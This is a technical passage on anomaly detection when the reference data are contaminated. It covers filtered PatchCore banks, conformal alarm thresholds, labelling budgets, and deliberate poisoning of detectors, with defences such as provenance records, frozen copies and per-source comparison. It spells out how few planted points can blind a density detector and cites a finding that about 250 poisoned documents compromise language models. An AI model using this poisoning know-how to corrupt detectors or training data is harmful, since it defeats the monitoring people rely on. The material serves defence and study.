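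Large banks are slow to search, so many detectors store only a selection. PatchCore, a widely used detector for product images, stores features of small image patches. It selects for coverage by repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured how this affects the share of outliers in the bank. They mixed defective images into the normal training images of two product photograph collections, MVTec and VisA, at an ε of 5 per cent, and stored 1 per cent of the patches. Coverage selection made defective patches, on average, 16 to 41 times as common in the bank as among the candidates, while random selection left their share unchanged.

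Selecting for coverage favours points far from everything else, whether they are defects or rare normal variation. It also removes the protection of a larger *k*, because a few stored patches can represent a whole dense cluster of inliers.

To clean the bank, Chae and colleagues drew 20 random subsets, each with a fifth of the training images. They scored each image by how poorly patches from the subsets that excluded it reproduced its own patches at the worst-matched 0.5 per cent of locations. They then built the bank from the best-matched 50 to 90 per cent of images, keeping its size and the rest of the detector the same. The frozen networks WRN50 and DINOv2 supplied the features. The detection scores are pixel-level average precision, which measures how accurately the detector marks the defective area, on a scale of 0 to 100.

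| Images and features | Unfiltered: score (defective share of bank) | Best-matched 50% of images | Best-matched 80% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec, WRN50 | 57.7 (6.5%) | 61.1 (0%) | 62.1 (0.009%) |
| MVTec, DINOv2 | 69.3 (9.5%) | 72.6 (0%) | 73.1 (0.010%) |
| VisA, WRN50 | 39.3 (3.7%) | 39.7 (0.003%) | 40.6 (0.046%) |
| VisA, DINOv2 | 47.3 (4.7%) | 51.6 (0.002%) | 53.9 (0.027%) |

Removing contaminated references improved the average score in all 12 comparisons, three for each row. The gain varied across products, and keeping 50 per cent of the images helped in only 89 of 162 individual cases. Keeping 80 per cent was better than keeping 50 per cent in all 12 comparisons, although it left slightly more defects in the bank in 11 of them.

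Chae and colleagues conclude that the cleanest bank is not the best one, though all the filtered banks are nearly clean and the differences between them are tiny compared with the first drop in contamination from several per cent. A more practical reading is that once most defects are gone, discarding normal images lowers the score more than leaving in the last few defects does. On six product categories with no contamination, keeping only half the images lowered the score by 0.9 points. Having more normal source images doesn't explain the benefit by itself, because a separate test that increased their number left the score slightly lower. Which normal appearances remain in the bank may matter more than how many images they come from.

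Their filter makes an assumption similar to the one behind trimming, that other images can't reproduce a defect. A typical MVTec category in the study has about 13 defective images among 255, so each subset contains two or three. If all 13 showed the same defect in the same form, those two or three could provide close matches for the defective images, which might then pass the filter. Like every method here except those using outside evidence, the filter removes varied defects more easily than a repeated one. A bank that adds new inputs during use has more chances to store a repeated defect.

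### Comparing the methods

The best method depends mainly on whether the operator can retrain the model and what they know about the outliers. With a few dozen features and one main group of inliers, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a sensible first choice because it doesn't rely on a partly trained model to identify outliers. The neural methods suit data that a single Gaussian doesn't fit.

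| Method | Treatment of suspected outliers | Source of ε | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum covariance determinant | Fits the tightest majority, then refits with nearby points | Operator sets the size of the majority | Discards rare normal groups; needs about five points per feature unless regularised |
| RobustRealNVP | Drops the least dense points at each step and limits steepness | Operator supplies it | Little gain on image features, even for clustered outliers |
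| Wrapper in *Beyond Clean Training Data* | Gradually lowers their weight | Estimated from scores during training | An accurate count doesn't identify the outliers |
| Adaptive rejection | Drops the highest scores and down-weights borderline ones | Implicit in the shape of the score distribution | Fails when the model learns outliers before inliers |
| Score correction by Patra and Ben Taieb | Leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores | Not needed | Needs evidence that separates the hidden outliers from rare inliers |
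| Filtered feature bank of Chae and colleagues | Excludes images that other images can't reproduce | Operator sets the share of images to keep | May keep repeated defects and lose rare normal appearances |

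## Setting the alarm threshold with contaminated calibration data

Robust fitting can restore the ranking of inputs, but the operator still has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm. In the worked example, that threshold always came from a clean calibration set. In practice, the calibration set comes from the same reference set as the fitting set and is about as contaminated.

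### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value ranks the anomaly score of a new input among the scores of the calibration points. With *n* calibration points X₁, …, Xₙ and an anomaly score *s*, the p-value of a new input *X* is

$$\hat p(X)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(X_i)\ge s(X)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below the target false-alarm rate, α. With 1,000 calibration points and a target of 2 per cent, it flags an input if at most 19 calibration points score at least as high. This sets the threshold at the 20th-highest calibration score.

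Suppose all the calibration points are inliers, independent of the data used to fit the density and drawn from the same distribution as the new inlier. The new inlier is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top 20 with probability 20/1,001, just under 2 per cent. This holds for any score, whether it comes from a KDE, a normalising flow or a random number generator. A bad score makes the detector miss OOD inputs, but the false-alarm rate stays where the operator set it, at least until the normal inputs drift.

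### What outliers in the calibration set change

Bashari and colleagues worked out what happens to this guarantee when *n*₀ of the calibration points are inliers and *n*₁ are outliers. If the new input is an inlier, their lemma gives

$$P(\hat p\le\alpha)\;\le\;\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\Big(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_1(\hat Q)\big]\Big)$$

Here Q̂ is the threshold computed from the contaminated set, and F̂₁(Q̂) is the share of calibration outliers that score at or below it. The expectation is over random draws of the data. The factor *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1), roughly the number of outliers per inlier, scales the effect. If the average share of outliers scoring above the threshold is greater than α, the bracket is positive and contamination lowers the bound on false alarms.

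The proof is mostly counting. Among the scores of the new input and the *n* calibration points, about α(*n* + 1) lie above the threshold. Some of these may belong to outliers, and the rest belong to inliers. There are *n*₀ + 1 inliers in total, including the new input, and each is equally likely to be the new one.

### Outliers that score high

Suppose the calibration set contains 950 inliers and 50 outliers, and every outlier scores above every inlier. At a target false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the 20 points above the threshold are all outliers. The lemma's bound on the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and the true rate is zero.

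This threshold misses most new outliers from the same source as the 50, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly. A new outlier is equally likely to take any of 51 places among the 50, and the detector flags it only if it lands in the top 20. The probability of detection is therefore 20/51, or about 39 per cent. At a target of 1 per cent, it falls to 10/51, or about 20 per cent.

Removing contamination from the density estimate can make the alarm threshold more sensitive to contamination in the calibration set. Suppose a robust fit has removed the cluster at 6 from the estimated density, so the scores are those of the clean estimate. At a target of 1 per cent, the 50 outliers in the calibration set raise the threshold from 4.06 to about 17.9. An input at 5 scores 12.4 and always passes, although fewer than one inlier in a million lies that far from 0. The ordinary KDE gives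 the cluster unremarkable scores, so the same outliers barely move its threshold.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes a similar situation in particle physics, where some of the signal leaks into the background sample. It says that calibration "fails safe" there because the leak reduces statistical power rather than causing a false discovery. That description is reasonable when a false discovery is the worst outcome, but not for a power plant, where the worst outcome is a missed fault.

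### Outliers that score low

If all 50 outliers score below every inlier, F̂₁(Q̂) is 1, the bracket becomes −0.02, and the bound rises from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, because 20 places are now divided among 951 inliers instead of 1,001. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) obtains the general form of this worst case, α/(1 − ε). Because the increase is proportional to α, even an ε of 20 per cent would raise a 2 per cent rate only to 2.5 per cent.

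In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) found the same asymmetry for prediction sets, which are ranges of answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. High-scoring outliers make the sets too wide but still valid. One of the paper's simpler bounds would allow a false-alarm rate of up to α + ε, or 7 per cent in this example, but it doesn't account for where the threshold lies and is much too pessimistic here.

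The two extremes give a range for any target. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, derive the corresponding limits on the threshold for regression. Translated into false-alarm rates, they run from (α − ε)/(1 − ε) to α/(1 − ε). The lower expression applies only when ε is below α. Otherwise high-scoring outliers can push the threshold up without limit. For an ε of 5 per cent and a large calibration set:

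| Target rate | False alarms if all outliers score high | False alarms if all score low | Detection of new outliers like the high-scoring ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.05% | 20% |
| 2% | 0% | 2.1% | 39% |
| 6% | 1.05% | 6.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 100% |

With the score fixed, contaminated calibration data mainly reduce detections, unless the contamination depends on the calibration scores. If an insider replaces the 50 highest-scoring of 1,000 clean points with ordinary-looking ones, the threshold falls to what was the 70th-highest score, and false alarms rise from 2 to 7 per cent. The lemma doesn't apply here because the remaining inliers are no longer a random sample. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which looks for anomalies in series of texts, reports inflated false alarms when the replaced references were selected by their scores. Switching to a different anomaly score did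 not fix the problem.

### Removing the highest scores

An operator can delete the calibration points with the highest scores, assuming they are the outliers. If the 50 highest-scoring points are exactly the outliers, deleting those 50 works perfectly. Deleting 100 also removes 50 inliers and raises the false alarm rate to about 7 per cent. Deleting 50 points from a clean set, which is almost what the insider in the previous example did, gives a rate of 6.9 per cent.

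Blind trimming also has the same effect as raising the target. With 1,000 scores, deleting the top 5 per cent and then applying a 2 per cent target puts the threshold at the 69th-highest original score. Leaving the set alone and raising the target to 6.9 per cent gives the same threshold, so trimming needs as much justification as openly raising the target.

### Labelling the highest scores

Bashari and colleagues propose using a small labelling budget on the same suspicious points. Someone inspects the *m* highest-scoring calibration points and deletes only the true outliers. The operator then computes p-values from the remaining calibration points.

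Proving that this is safe takes some care because high-scoring calibration points are inspected and the new input is not. The proof compares the method with a hypothetical version that includes the new input in the ranking and labels one more point, which makes all the inliers interchangeable again. The resulting bound is the earlier one, but counting only the remaining outliers, plus 1/(*n*₀ + 1). It requires *m* to be at most α(*n* + 1), so that labelling affects only points above the threshold.

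In the example with 50 high-scoring outliers and a target of 2 per cent, that condition allows 20 labels.

| Points labelled | Outliers left | Detection of similar new outliers | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 39% | 0% |
| 20 | 30 | 76% | 0% |
| 32 | 18 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 2.0% |

The operator can fully restore detection of these faults without finding every outlier. Here 32 labels are enough, because fewer outliers then remain than there are places above the threshold. They are also enough for milder faults that score between the inliers and the outliers. The guarantee allows about α*n* labels, and the threshold leaves room for about α*n* outliers. If the outliers are well separated, labelling within the guarantee is therefore enough when ε is below roughly twice the target rate.

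A person labelling the data can delete inliers by mistake, which causes the same problem as blind trimming. Each high-scoring inlier wrongly deleted from a set of 1,000 adds about 0.1 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so ten such mistakes raise it from 2 per cent to 3. Strange-looking inliers are the most likely to be deleted by mistake, so keeping doubtful points is safer for the false-alarm rate.

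### Using only a small clean set

The same budget could instead be used to label random points and keep the inliers as a small, clean calibration set. But a small set limits how low the false-alarm target can be. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that a conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration points. With 50 clean points, a detector can't produce a p-value below about 2 per cent, so it never raises an alarm at a target of 1 per cent. It needs 99 clean points for a 1 per cent target and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

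Even with 99 points, the threshold can vary considerably between calibration sets. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets the operator might have drawn, not a guarantee for the one they have. With 99 points and a 1 per cent target, there is about a one in 20 chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 3 per cent. With 999 points, there is the same chance that it exceeds about 1.6 per cent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* also offers p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the particular calibration set in use, but they detect fewer outliers.

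### How the remedies compare on images

Bashari and colleagues tested all of these on photographs from CIFAR-10, with outliers from six other image collections. They used a detector based on a classifier's outputs instead of a density, but the argument about thresholds applies to any score. Each calibration set had 3,000 images. The table gives averages over the six collections for a contamination share of 5 per cent and a target of 1 per cent.

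| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Detection relative to untreated | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.4% | 1.00 | 12% |
| Highest 5% of scores deleted | 3.6% | 4.16 | 50% |
| 50 highest scores labelled, outliers deleted | 0.8% | 1.79 | 22% |
| Inliers among 50 randomly labelled images | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| All outliers deleted (not feasible in practice) | 0.9% | 1.96 | 24% |

Blind trimming raises more than three times as many false alarms as the operator asked for, which is why it seems to detect the most outliers. Labelling 50 points gives most of the benefit of a fully clean set, even though it could remove at most a third of the 150 outliers. The theorem allows only 30 labels at this target, but false alarms stayed below 1 per cent with 50. Bashari and colleagues attribute this robustness to the fact that the outliers were not placed adversarially.

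The relative figures make the result look slightly better than it is. Even a threshold set on fully clean calibration data caught only about a quarter of the outliers, because the score separates these images poorly at such a low false-alarm rate.

The remedies differ less when contamination is light. At an ε of 1 per cent and the same target, labelling 50 images gave the same detection rate as a fully clean set, 1.17 times the untreated rate. On a table of space-shuttle measurements with an ε of 3 per cent and a target of 2 per cent, 40 to 50 labels made the results nearly indistinguishable from those of a clean set. Labelling fell further short of a fully clean set as contamination grew, partly because Bashari and colleagues contaminated the training data as well. This weakened the detector, so fewer outliers were among the top-scoring points, which are the ones chosen for labelling.

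### When trimming without labels can work

Blind trimming fails because it selects calibration points by the same score that sets the threshold. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses what happens when a separate score decides which points to remove. If trimming keeps a share *p_c* of the inliers and a share *p_d* of the outliers, the contamination share among the points that remain is

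$$\tilde\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon\,p_d}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_c+\varepsilon\,p_d}$$

Wang studies prediction sets, but the result carries over to alarms. Apart from the usual α, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most

$$(1-\tilde\varepsilon)\,\Delta+\tilde\varepsilon\,D$$

Δ is the largest increase that trimming causes in the share of inliers scoring below any given level. *D* is the corresponding gap between the retained outliers and the full population of inliers. Wang shows that Δ depends on the covariance, among inliers, between surviving the trim and having a low anomaly score. If the two are independent, Δ is zero and removing inliers does no harm beyond shrinking the set. If the operator trims by the anomaly score itself, Δ equals the share of inliers removed, so deleting the top 5 per cent of a clean set adds nearly 5 points to the false-alarm rate.

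Trimming therefore preserves the false-alarm rate when it removes many more outliers than inliers and does not favour some inliers over others. In Wang's main simulation, 20 per cent of the calibration points were outliers with unusual inputs but low scores, and the target error rate was 10 per cent. Without trimming, the actual error rate was 12.9 per cent. A cut that removed 5 per cent of the inliers lowered it to 11.4 per cent, and one that removed only 1 per cent lowered it to 10.5 per cent, close to the 10.2 per cent obtained with clean data. Both cuts removed nearly all the outliers, so the second did better because it removed fewer inliers.

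Trimming worked much less well on real data. Wang used census records from California as inliers and mixed in records from Texas, New York and Florida. Trimming with three standard outlier scores, including an isolation forest and the Mahalanobis distance, kept about 95 per cent of both groups, so the contamination share stayed the same. Across all the tests, the error rate changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. There was little error to correct in that case, but an operator who assumed trimming had cleaned the set would have been wrong.

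For a density-based detector, the most promising separate evidence probably comes from outside the measurements, such as maintenance records, the supplier of each batch or each record's arrival time. Suppose that deleting every record made shortly before a repair removes 80 per cent of the outliers and 5 per cent of the inliers, and that the deleted inliers score like any others. The contamination share then falls from 5 to 1.1 per cent, and false alarms do not increase. But if machines run hotter, though still normally, before a scheduled service, the deleted inliers are not typical, and removing them again distorts the tail of the inlier scores.

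The trimming cut-off also has to be chosen without using the calibration set. Choosing it from the calibration scores invalidates the ranking argument, and Wang's substitute bound for that case includes a penalty that grows with the number of cut-offs tried.

### Combining a small clean set with a large contaminated one

A newer method, from *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses the small clean set as a check on the large contaminated one. It raises an alarm if either the clean set alone justifies one at the target false-alarm rate, or the pooled data justify one at the target rate and the clean set justifies one at a slightly higher rate. The false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed the higher rate, however bad the contaminated data are.

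In their single-input tests, the clean set had 40 inliers, the target false-alarm rate was 2 per cent and the higher rate was 3 per cent. The smallest p-value that 40 points can give is 1/41, or 2.4 per cent, so the clean set alone could never trigger an alarm at the target rate. It could confirm one at the higher rate if the input scored above all 40 clean points. They set the finer threshold with the contaminated set of 2,500 points, after blindly trimming the highest 2.5 per cent of scores. Across three tabular datasets, detection was much better than with the clean set alone and approached that of a fully clean set, with false alarms close to the target.

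This makes blind trimming usable, because the clean set limits how far trimming can raise the false-alarm rate. The operator must accept a worst-case rate above the target, and the clean set must still be large enough to give a p-value below that worst-case rate. With a target of 1 per cent and a worst-case rate of 1.5 per cent, for example, the clean set would need at least 66 inliers.

### Choosing the target rate and the labelling budget

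The target rate should be based on how many alarms people can review. A system that handles 10,000 inputs a day might need a target of 0.1 per cent, and contamination does much more damage at a rate that low. With 1,000 calibration points, the detector then flags only inputs that score above all of them, so a single high-scoring outlier in the set is enough to make it miss half of all similar faults.

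The operator next needs an upper limit on ε, which the random audit described earlier can provide. If the audit finds three outliers among 300 reference points, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 2.6 per cent, or 26 outliers in a calibration set of 1,000. At a target false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the operator can label up to 20 points under the guarantee. If all 26 outliers score high, labelling removes 20 and leaves six, too few to prevent detection of similar faults. The false-alarm rate would then be about 1.3 per cent. In any other case the theorem covers, it would be at most about 2.2 per cent.

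The comparison between ε and α decides how much labelling is worth doing:

- If the upper limit on ε is well below α, the threshold is already nearly right, and a few labels at the top of the ranking are enough.
- If it is between α and 2α, the operator should use the full allowance of α(*n* + 1) labels.
- If it is above 2α, the allowance may not be enough. Collecting more calibration data from the same source doesn't help, because the number of outliers grows as fast as the allowance. The operator can raise the target, remove outliers using separate evidence, or label more points than the theorem covers.

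Labelling beyond the allowance worked in the experiments of Bashari and colleagues, but the operator should still check the finished threshold on inliers that weren't used to choose it. Wang recommends this check for any trimmed set, since contaminated data alone can't reveal the error rate on clean inputs. If the detector flags no more than eight of 500 such inliers, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 3 per cent. A detector whose true rate is 1 per cent will usually pass this test.

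The calculations are simple, and software exists for them. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents nonconform, a package that turns the scores of existing detectors into conformal p-values. Software can't do the inspection, however. Labelling from the top of the ranking finds only outliers that already have unusual scores. If the operator finds none there, the threshold is probably sound, but the fitted density may still accept other outliers as normal. If the inspection turns up a repeated fault, the operator should look for it in the fitting set too. Refitting the density using what the labels revealed makes it depend on the calibration set, so the new detector needs new calibration points.

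## Checking a reference set that may have been corrupted on purpose

Labelling the highest-scoring calibration points finds outliers where the fitted density is still low. It can miss planted points, which are outliers added to the reference set on purpose. Accidental outliers lie wherever a fault or a filing error puts them, but an attacker puts planted points where they want a later input to pass. A few can therefore be enough, and the detector keeps working on inputs elsewhere.

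Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, define the attacker's goal as making the detector miss one chosen attack while raising no false alerts on untainted data. Average performance is therefore weak evidence of whether the attack succeeded. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured this on image classifiers trained with a planted trigger, a small pattern that changes the classifier's answer. The trigger worked in 96.7 to 100 per cent of attempts. Accuracy on clothing images without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, even when a fifth of the training data carried it.

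In the worked example, too, the detector accepts inputs at 6 if 14 of the 1,000 reference points lie exactly at 6 and the rest are inliers. Its false-alarm rate rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent.

### How many planted points are enough

The figure of 14 comes from comparing two heights. Suppose the inliers follow a standard normal distribution in *d* dimensions, and let *r* be the radius beyond which the chosen share of inliers lies, which is 2.58 for 1 per cent in one dimension. The expected KDE at that radius, and so the density at the alarm threshold, is

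$$\big(2\pi(1+h^2)\big)^{-d/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2(1+h^2)}\right)$$

If a share *q* of the reference points lies at a single remote spot, their bumps add up there to a height of *q*(2π*h*²)^(−*d*/2). Setting the two heights equal gives the share that just lifts the spot to the threshold:

$$q=\left(\frac{h^2}{1+h^2}\right)^{d/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2(1+h^2)}\right)$$

| Dimensions | Bandwidth | Share needed at a 1% cutoff | Points needed in a set of 1,000 |
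|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.12% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.013% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.004% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.000003% | 1 |

The share falls so quickly because the inliers spread over a volume that grows with every dimension, while each bump stays narrow and tall. In ten dimensions the share is about 3 in 100 million, so one planted point is enough unless the reference set has more than about 34 million points. With 1,000 reference points, any later input within about 2.3 units of the planted point passes.

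To corrupt an ordinary KDE, an attacker must plant a certain share of the reference set, so ten times as much clean data means ten times as many planted points. A detector that uses the distance to the *k*th neighbour lacks this protection, because *k* copies of a point reduce the distance at that point to zero however large the set is. Something similar seems to hold for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents compromised models across sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

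### What the robust estimators do with one point and with many

Down-weighting with Hampel's loss and the cut-offs of Kim and Scott gives a single planted point zero weight, as it does any isolated outlier. In ten dimensions with *h* = 0.5, however, two identical planted points keep their full weight. Nearly all the estimated density at a typical inlier comes from its own kernel, so each planted point has about twice that density. Checking for near-duplicates before fitting mostly solves this problem, although frozen sensors and quiet processes also produce repeated records. In one dimension, the weights remove a cluster of 14 points but, as shown earlier, not one that makes up 15 per cent of the set.

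With the block medians of Humbert and colleagues, the number of blocks needed depends only on the number of planted points. Each planted point can spoil one block, and most blocks must be unspoiled, so one planted point requires three blocks in any number of dimensions. Fourteen require 29 blocks of about 34 points each, which is still workable in one dimension. Two hundred require 401 blocks of two or three points each, which are too small to give a useful density estimate.

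The coarser detectors in Ozbek and colleagues' water-treatment tests also offer some protection. The isolation forest lost no accuracy under any kind or amount of contamination tested, and a detector built from one histogram per reading lost at most 0.007 in F1. However, these detectors are less accurate on clean data, so the operator gives up some accuracy even when there is no attack.

The same tests included a crude form of targeting, which inserted the attack records closest to the average normal record. At low shares, this often did less harm than inserting randomly chosen attack records, but the detectors based on close neighbours still failed badly when the inserted records numbered 10 per cent of the normal ones. Ozbek and colleagues warn against concluding from this that targeting is weak. Their rule ignored which later input an attacker might care about, whereas 14 points are enough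 in the worked example because they are chosen to affect a particular later input.

### How far an attacker can move a detector that keeps learning

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved limits for a simple detector that updates itself with new data. It stores the mean of its reference points and flags any input further than a fixed radius from that mean. The attacker knows everything about the detector but can only add points that it accepts, so each one lies within a radius of the current mean. Starting from *n* clean points, *i* planted points can move the mean by the following number of radii at most, if no other data arrive:

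| Treatment of old points | Largest displacement | Planted points for 1 radius, n = 1,000 | For 5 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | about 1,700 | about 147,000 |
| Replace one with each new point | *i*/*n* | 1,000 | 5,000 |

With unlimited memory, each planted point counts for less than the one before, so their combined effect grows only logarithmically with their number. A fixed window removes this protection, and discarding the stored point nearest to each new one doesn't restore it.

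A limit on the attacker's share of the incoming data helps far more. Suppose that share is ν and the window holds *n* points. With probability ν the next point is planted and pushes the mean forward by at most 1/*n* of a radius. With probability 1 − ν it is an inlier, which on average pulls the mean back by *D*/*n*, where *D* is the current displacement in radii. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected displacement never exceeds

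$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

At a share of 5 per cent this is 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The proof assumes at first that the detector accepts every inlier. Kloft and Laskov drop that assumption by adding a rule: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, updating stops and the detector returns to a safe state. The bound becomes

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

or 0.058 radii for an α of 0.5 per cent. Both bounds also assume that the normal inputs do not drift.

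They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker needed to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack predicted to need 15.2 per cent, the attacker failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16. Supplying that much traffic would be hard on a busy public site but much easier on a quiet internal system.

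The bound gives a KDE much less protection. Kloft and Laskov note that their detector becomes a kernel density estimator if it treats each point as a Gaussian bump. The radius is then a distance between functions. In the worked example, an input at 6 lies only about 0.012 radii outside the boundary, because all bumps that don't overlap are nearly the same distance apart. Solving for ν gives a share of about 1.1 per cent, close to the 14 points in 1,000 found above. A cap of 5 per cent would therefore protect the web detector from nearly all the attacks tested, but it would not protect this KDE from the attack in the example.

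### Evidence from a water-treatment plant

Kravchik and Shabtai found that corrupting a detector was harder than these calculations suggest. They tried to corrupt an autoencoder that retrains periodically on new readings from the same water-treatment testbed that Ozbek and colleagues used. The attacker knew the detector fully and could falsify sensor readings, but only readings that raised no alert entered the training data. They could hide some attacks of limited types and sizes in synthetic data, but on the testbed data the detector withstood all ten relevant attacks.

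Ozbek and colleagues, by contrast, halved the accuracy of several detectors by adding attack records equal to only 1 per cent of the normal ones. The two studies used different detectors, but the difference in the attacker's access probably explains more of the gap. In the first study, every false reading had to look acceptable to the detector and also went to the plant's controller. In Ozbek's, complete attack records went straight into the archive unchecked. Controlling who can write to the archive may therefore matter more than the choice of estimator.

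### Why held-out data from the same source reveal nothing

People often check a fitted model by holding back part of the data and seeing how well the model predicts it. This fails when the planted points are in both parts. Suppose the operator splits the 1,000 points at random into halves, and seven of the 14 planted points land in each. They still make up 1.4 per cent of the half used for fitting, so the detector accepts inputs at 6. It also accepts the seven planted points in the held-out half, so its false-alarm rate there looks like the intended 1 per cent.

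A detector fitted without the planted points would look worse. Of the 500 held-out points, it would flag the same five or so inliers and all seven planted points, for an apparent false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent. An operator choosing on this evidence would keep the corrupted detector, and more held-out data from the same source would make that mistake more certain.

Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that assuming uncontaminated validation and test data may be optimistic for a plant where the same error spreads to every split. A useful check needs something the attacker could not reach, such as an older copy of the data, another data source, or a person who knows the process.

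### Provenance records and a frozen copy

The first checks use a provenance record and need no judgement about what a normal input looks like. The record lists where each reference point came from, when it arrived, and who or what has changed it since. It shows which points have no known origin, when bursts of additions came at odd times, and which edits were made by accounts that had no reason to make them. The later checks also depend on it, because comparing sources or deleting a bad one requires knowing which points belong to each source.

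Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, point out that standard security practice does not cover insiders or attackers who impersonate a trusted source. Even a genuine digital signature proves only who published a file, and the contents can still be corrupted. For example, some datasets come from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which can include malicious edits that volunteers have not yet reversed. A tampered sensor creates the same problem, since its false readings arrive through the legitimate channel.

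A frozen copy is a dated version of the reference set, stored where the people and programs that edit the working set cannot change it. The operator also stores a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short code that changes if any record changes. Comparing the frozen copy with the working set gives an exact list of additions, deletions and alterations. Even one planted point appears on the list, though the comparison misses anything planted before the freeze. If the working set has legitimately grown by thousands of records, the list will also be too long to read without help from the provenance record.

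Comparing summary statistics is no substitute for comparing records, because it can miss a small number of planted points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, checks whether two samples share a distribution by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative frequencies. With 1,000 points in each sample, the gap must be at least about 0.06 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, but fourteen planted points create a gap of at most 0.014. Monitoring for drift has the same weakness, and Esfandiari and colleagues add that many attacks leave validation performance unchanged.

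One statistical test checks for corruption in a source that was once known to be clean. It provably detects effective corruption more often than guessing would, a weak guarantee but one that holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The test did about as well as the best existing method on traffic signs and small photographs. It looks for triggers in labelled data, so its value for an unlabelled reference set is uncertain.

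### Comparing detectors fitted to separate sources

When the reference set comes from several sensors, sites or suppliers, the operator can fit a detector to each source's data and look for inputs on which the detectors disagree. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, explain how much separating the data by source can reduce error. If an adversary controls a share β of a pooled sample, no estimator can guarantee a total error below β, however large the sample. If the data come in labelled batches of *n* points and the adversary controls a share β of the *batches*, the unavoidable error drops to about β/√*n*. With β = 5 per cent and batches of 200, that is roughly 0.004 instead of 0.05.

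Batches help because each one can be compared with the others. A corrupted batch that shifts some probability by much more than sampling noise stands out, and one that stays within the noise can do little damage. Even with three batches, one of them corrupted, averaging the two estimates that agree best works well. Jain and Orlitsky also give a practical algorithm for many batches, which in simulations did nearly as well as an estimator given a list of the bad batches. Their results cover distributions over a list of categories. *Robust Density Estimation from Batches* (2021) describes extensions to continuous densities, including mixtures of normal distributions.

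These error figures describe the whole distribution, so they can look excellent even when a detector fails at one spot. Comparing the detectors directly is therefore more useful. Suppose the 1,000 points of the worked example come from five sources of 200, and all 14 planted points are in one of them. They make up 7 per cent of that source and raise its density at 6 to 0.093, five times the threshold. The detectors fitted to the other four sources give a density of practically zero there, so the disagreement is obvious. But three planted points in every source would raise all five densities to about 0.020, just above the threshold of 0.018. All five detectors would then accept inputs at 6, and comparing them would not reveal the planted points.

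Time periods can serve as sources if nothing else separates the data. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues cut about 500 hours of network traffic into slices of three to five hours and fitted a small detector to each. They then ran every detector on every packet and removed packets that too many detectors flagged as abnormal from the training data. The average detection rate rose fivefold. If the method keeps packets flagged by at most a share *V* of the detectors, it removes an attack only if the attack has contaminated fewer than 1 − *V* of the slices. With *V* at one half, an attack present in most of the slices stays in the training data.

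For attacks that persist at one site, Cretu and colleagues suggest that sites exchange models of their abnormal traffic. Data that look normal at one site but match another site's abnormal model then get a closer inspection. An attacker would have to tailor the deception to every site. The method works less well when sites legitimately differ, as the two solar plants did, because most disagreements then come from those differences rather than from an attack. Voting across time also discards rare normal states, because they occur in few time slices.

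### Testing with known anomalies

The operator can also keep a private list of past faults, simulated attacks and other inputs that must raise an alarm, and score them after every change to the reference set. This takes seconds and tests the detector directly, but it only catches planted points close to an input on the list. In the ten-dimensional example, one planted point affects the alarm only within about 2.3 units, so a known fault further away scores as it did before.

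Comparing the scores themselves with those from the frozen copy can reveal slightly more than comparing alarms alone. In the worked example with 14 planted points at 6, a test input at 5 still raises an alarm, but its score falls from 12.4 to 9.5. No change among the inliers would explain such a fall. The score of an input at 4 doesn't change measurably.

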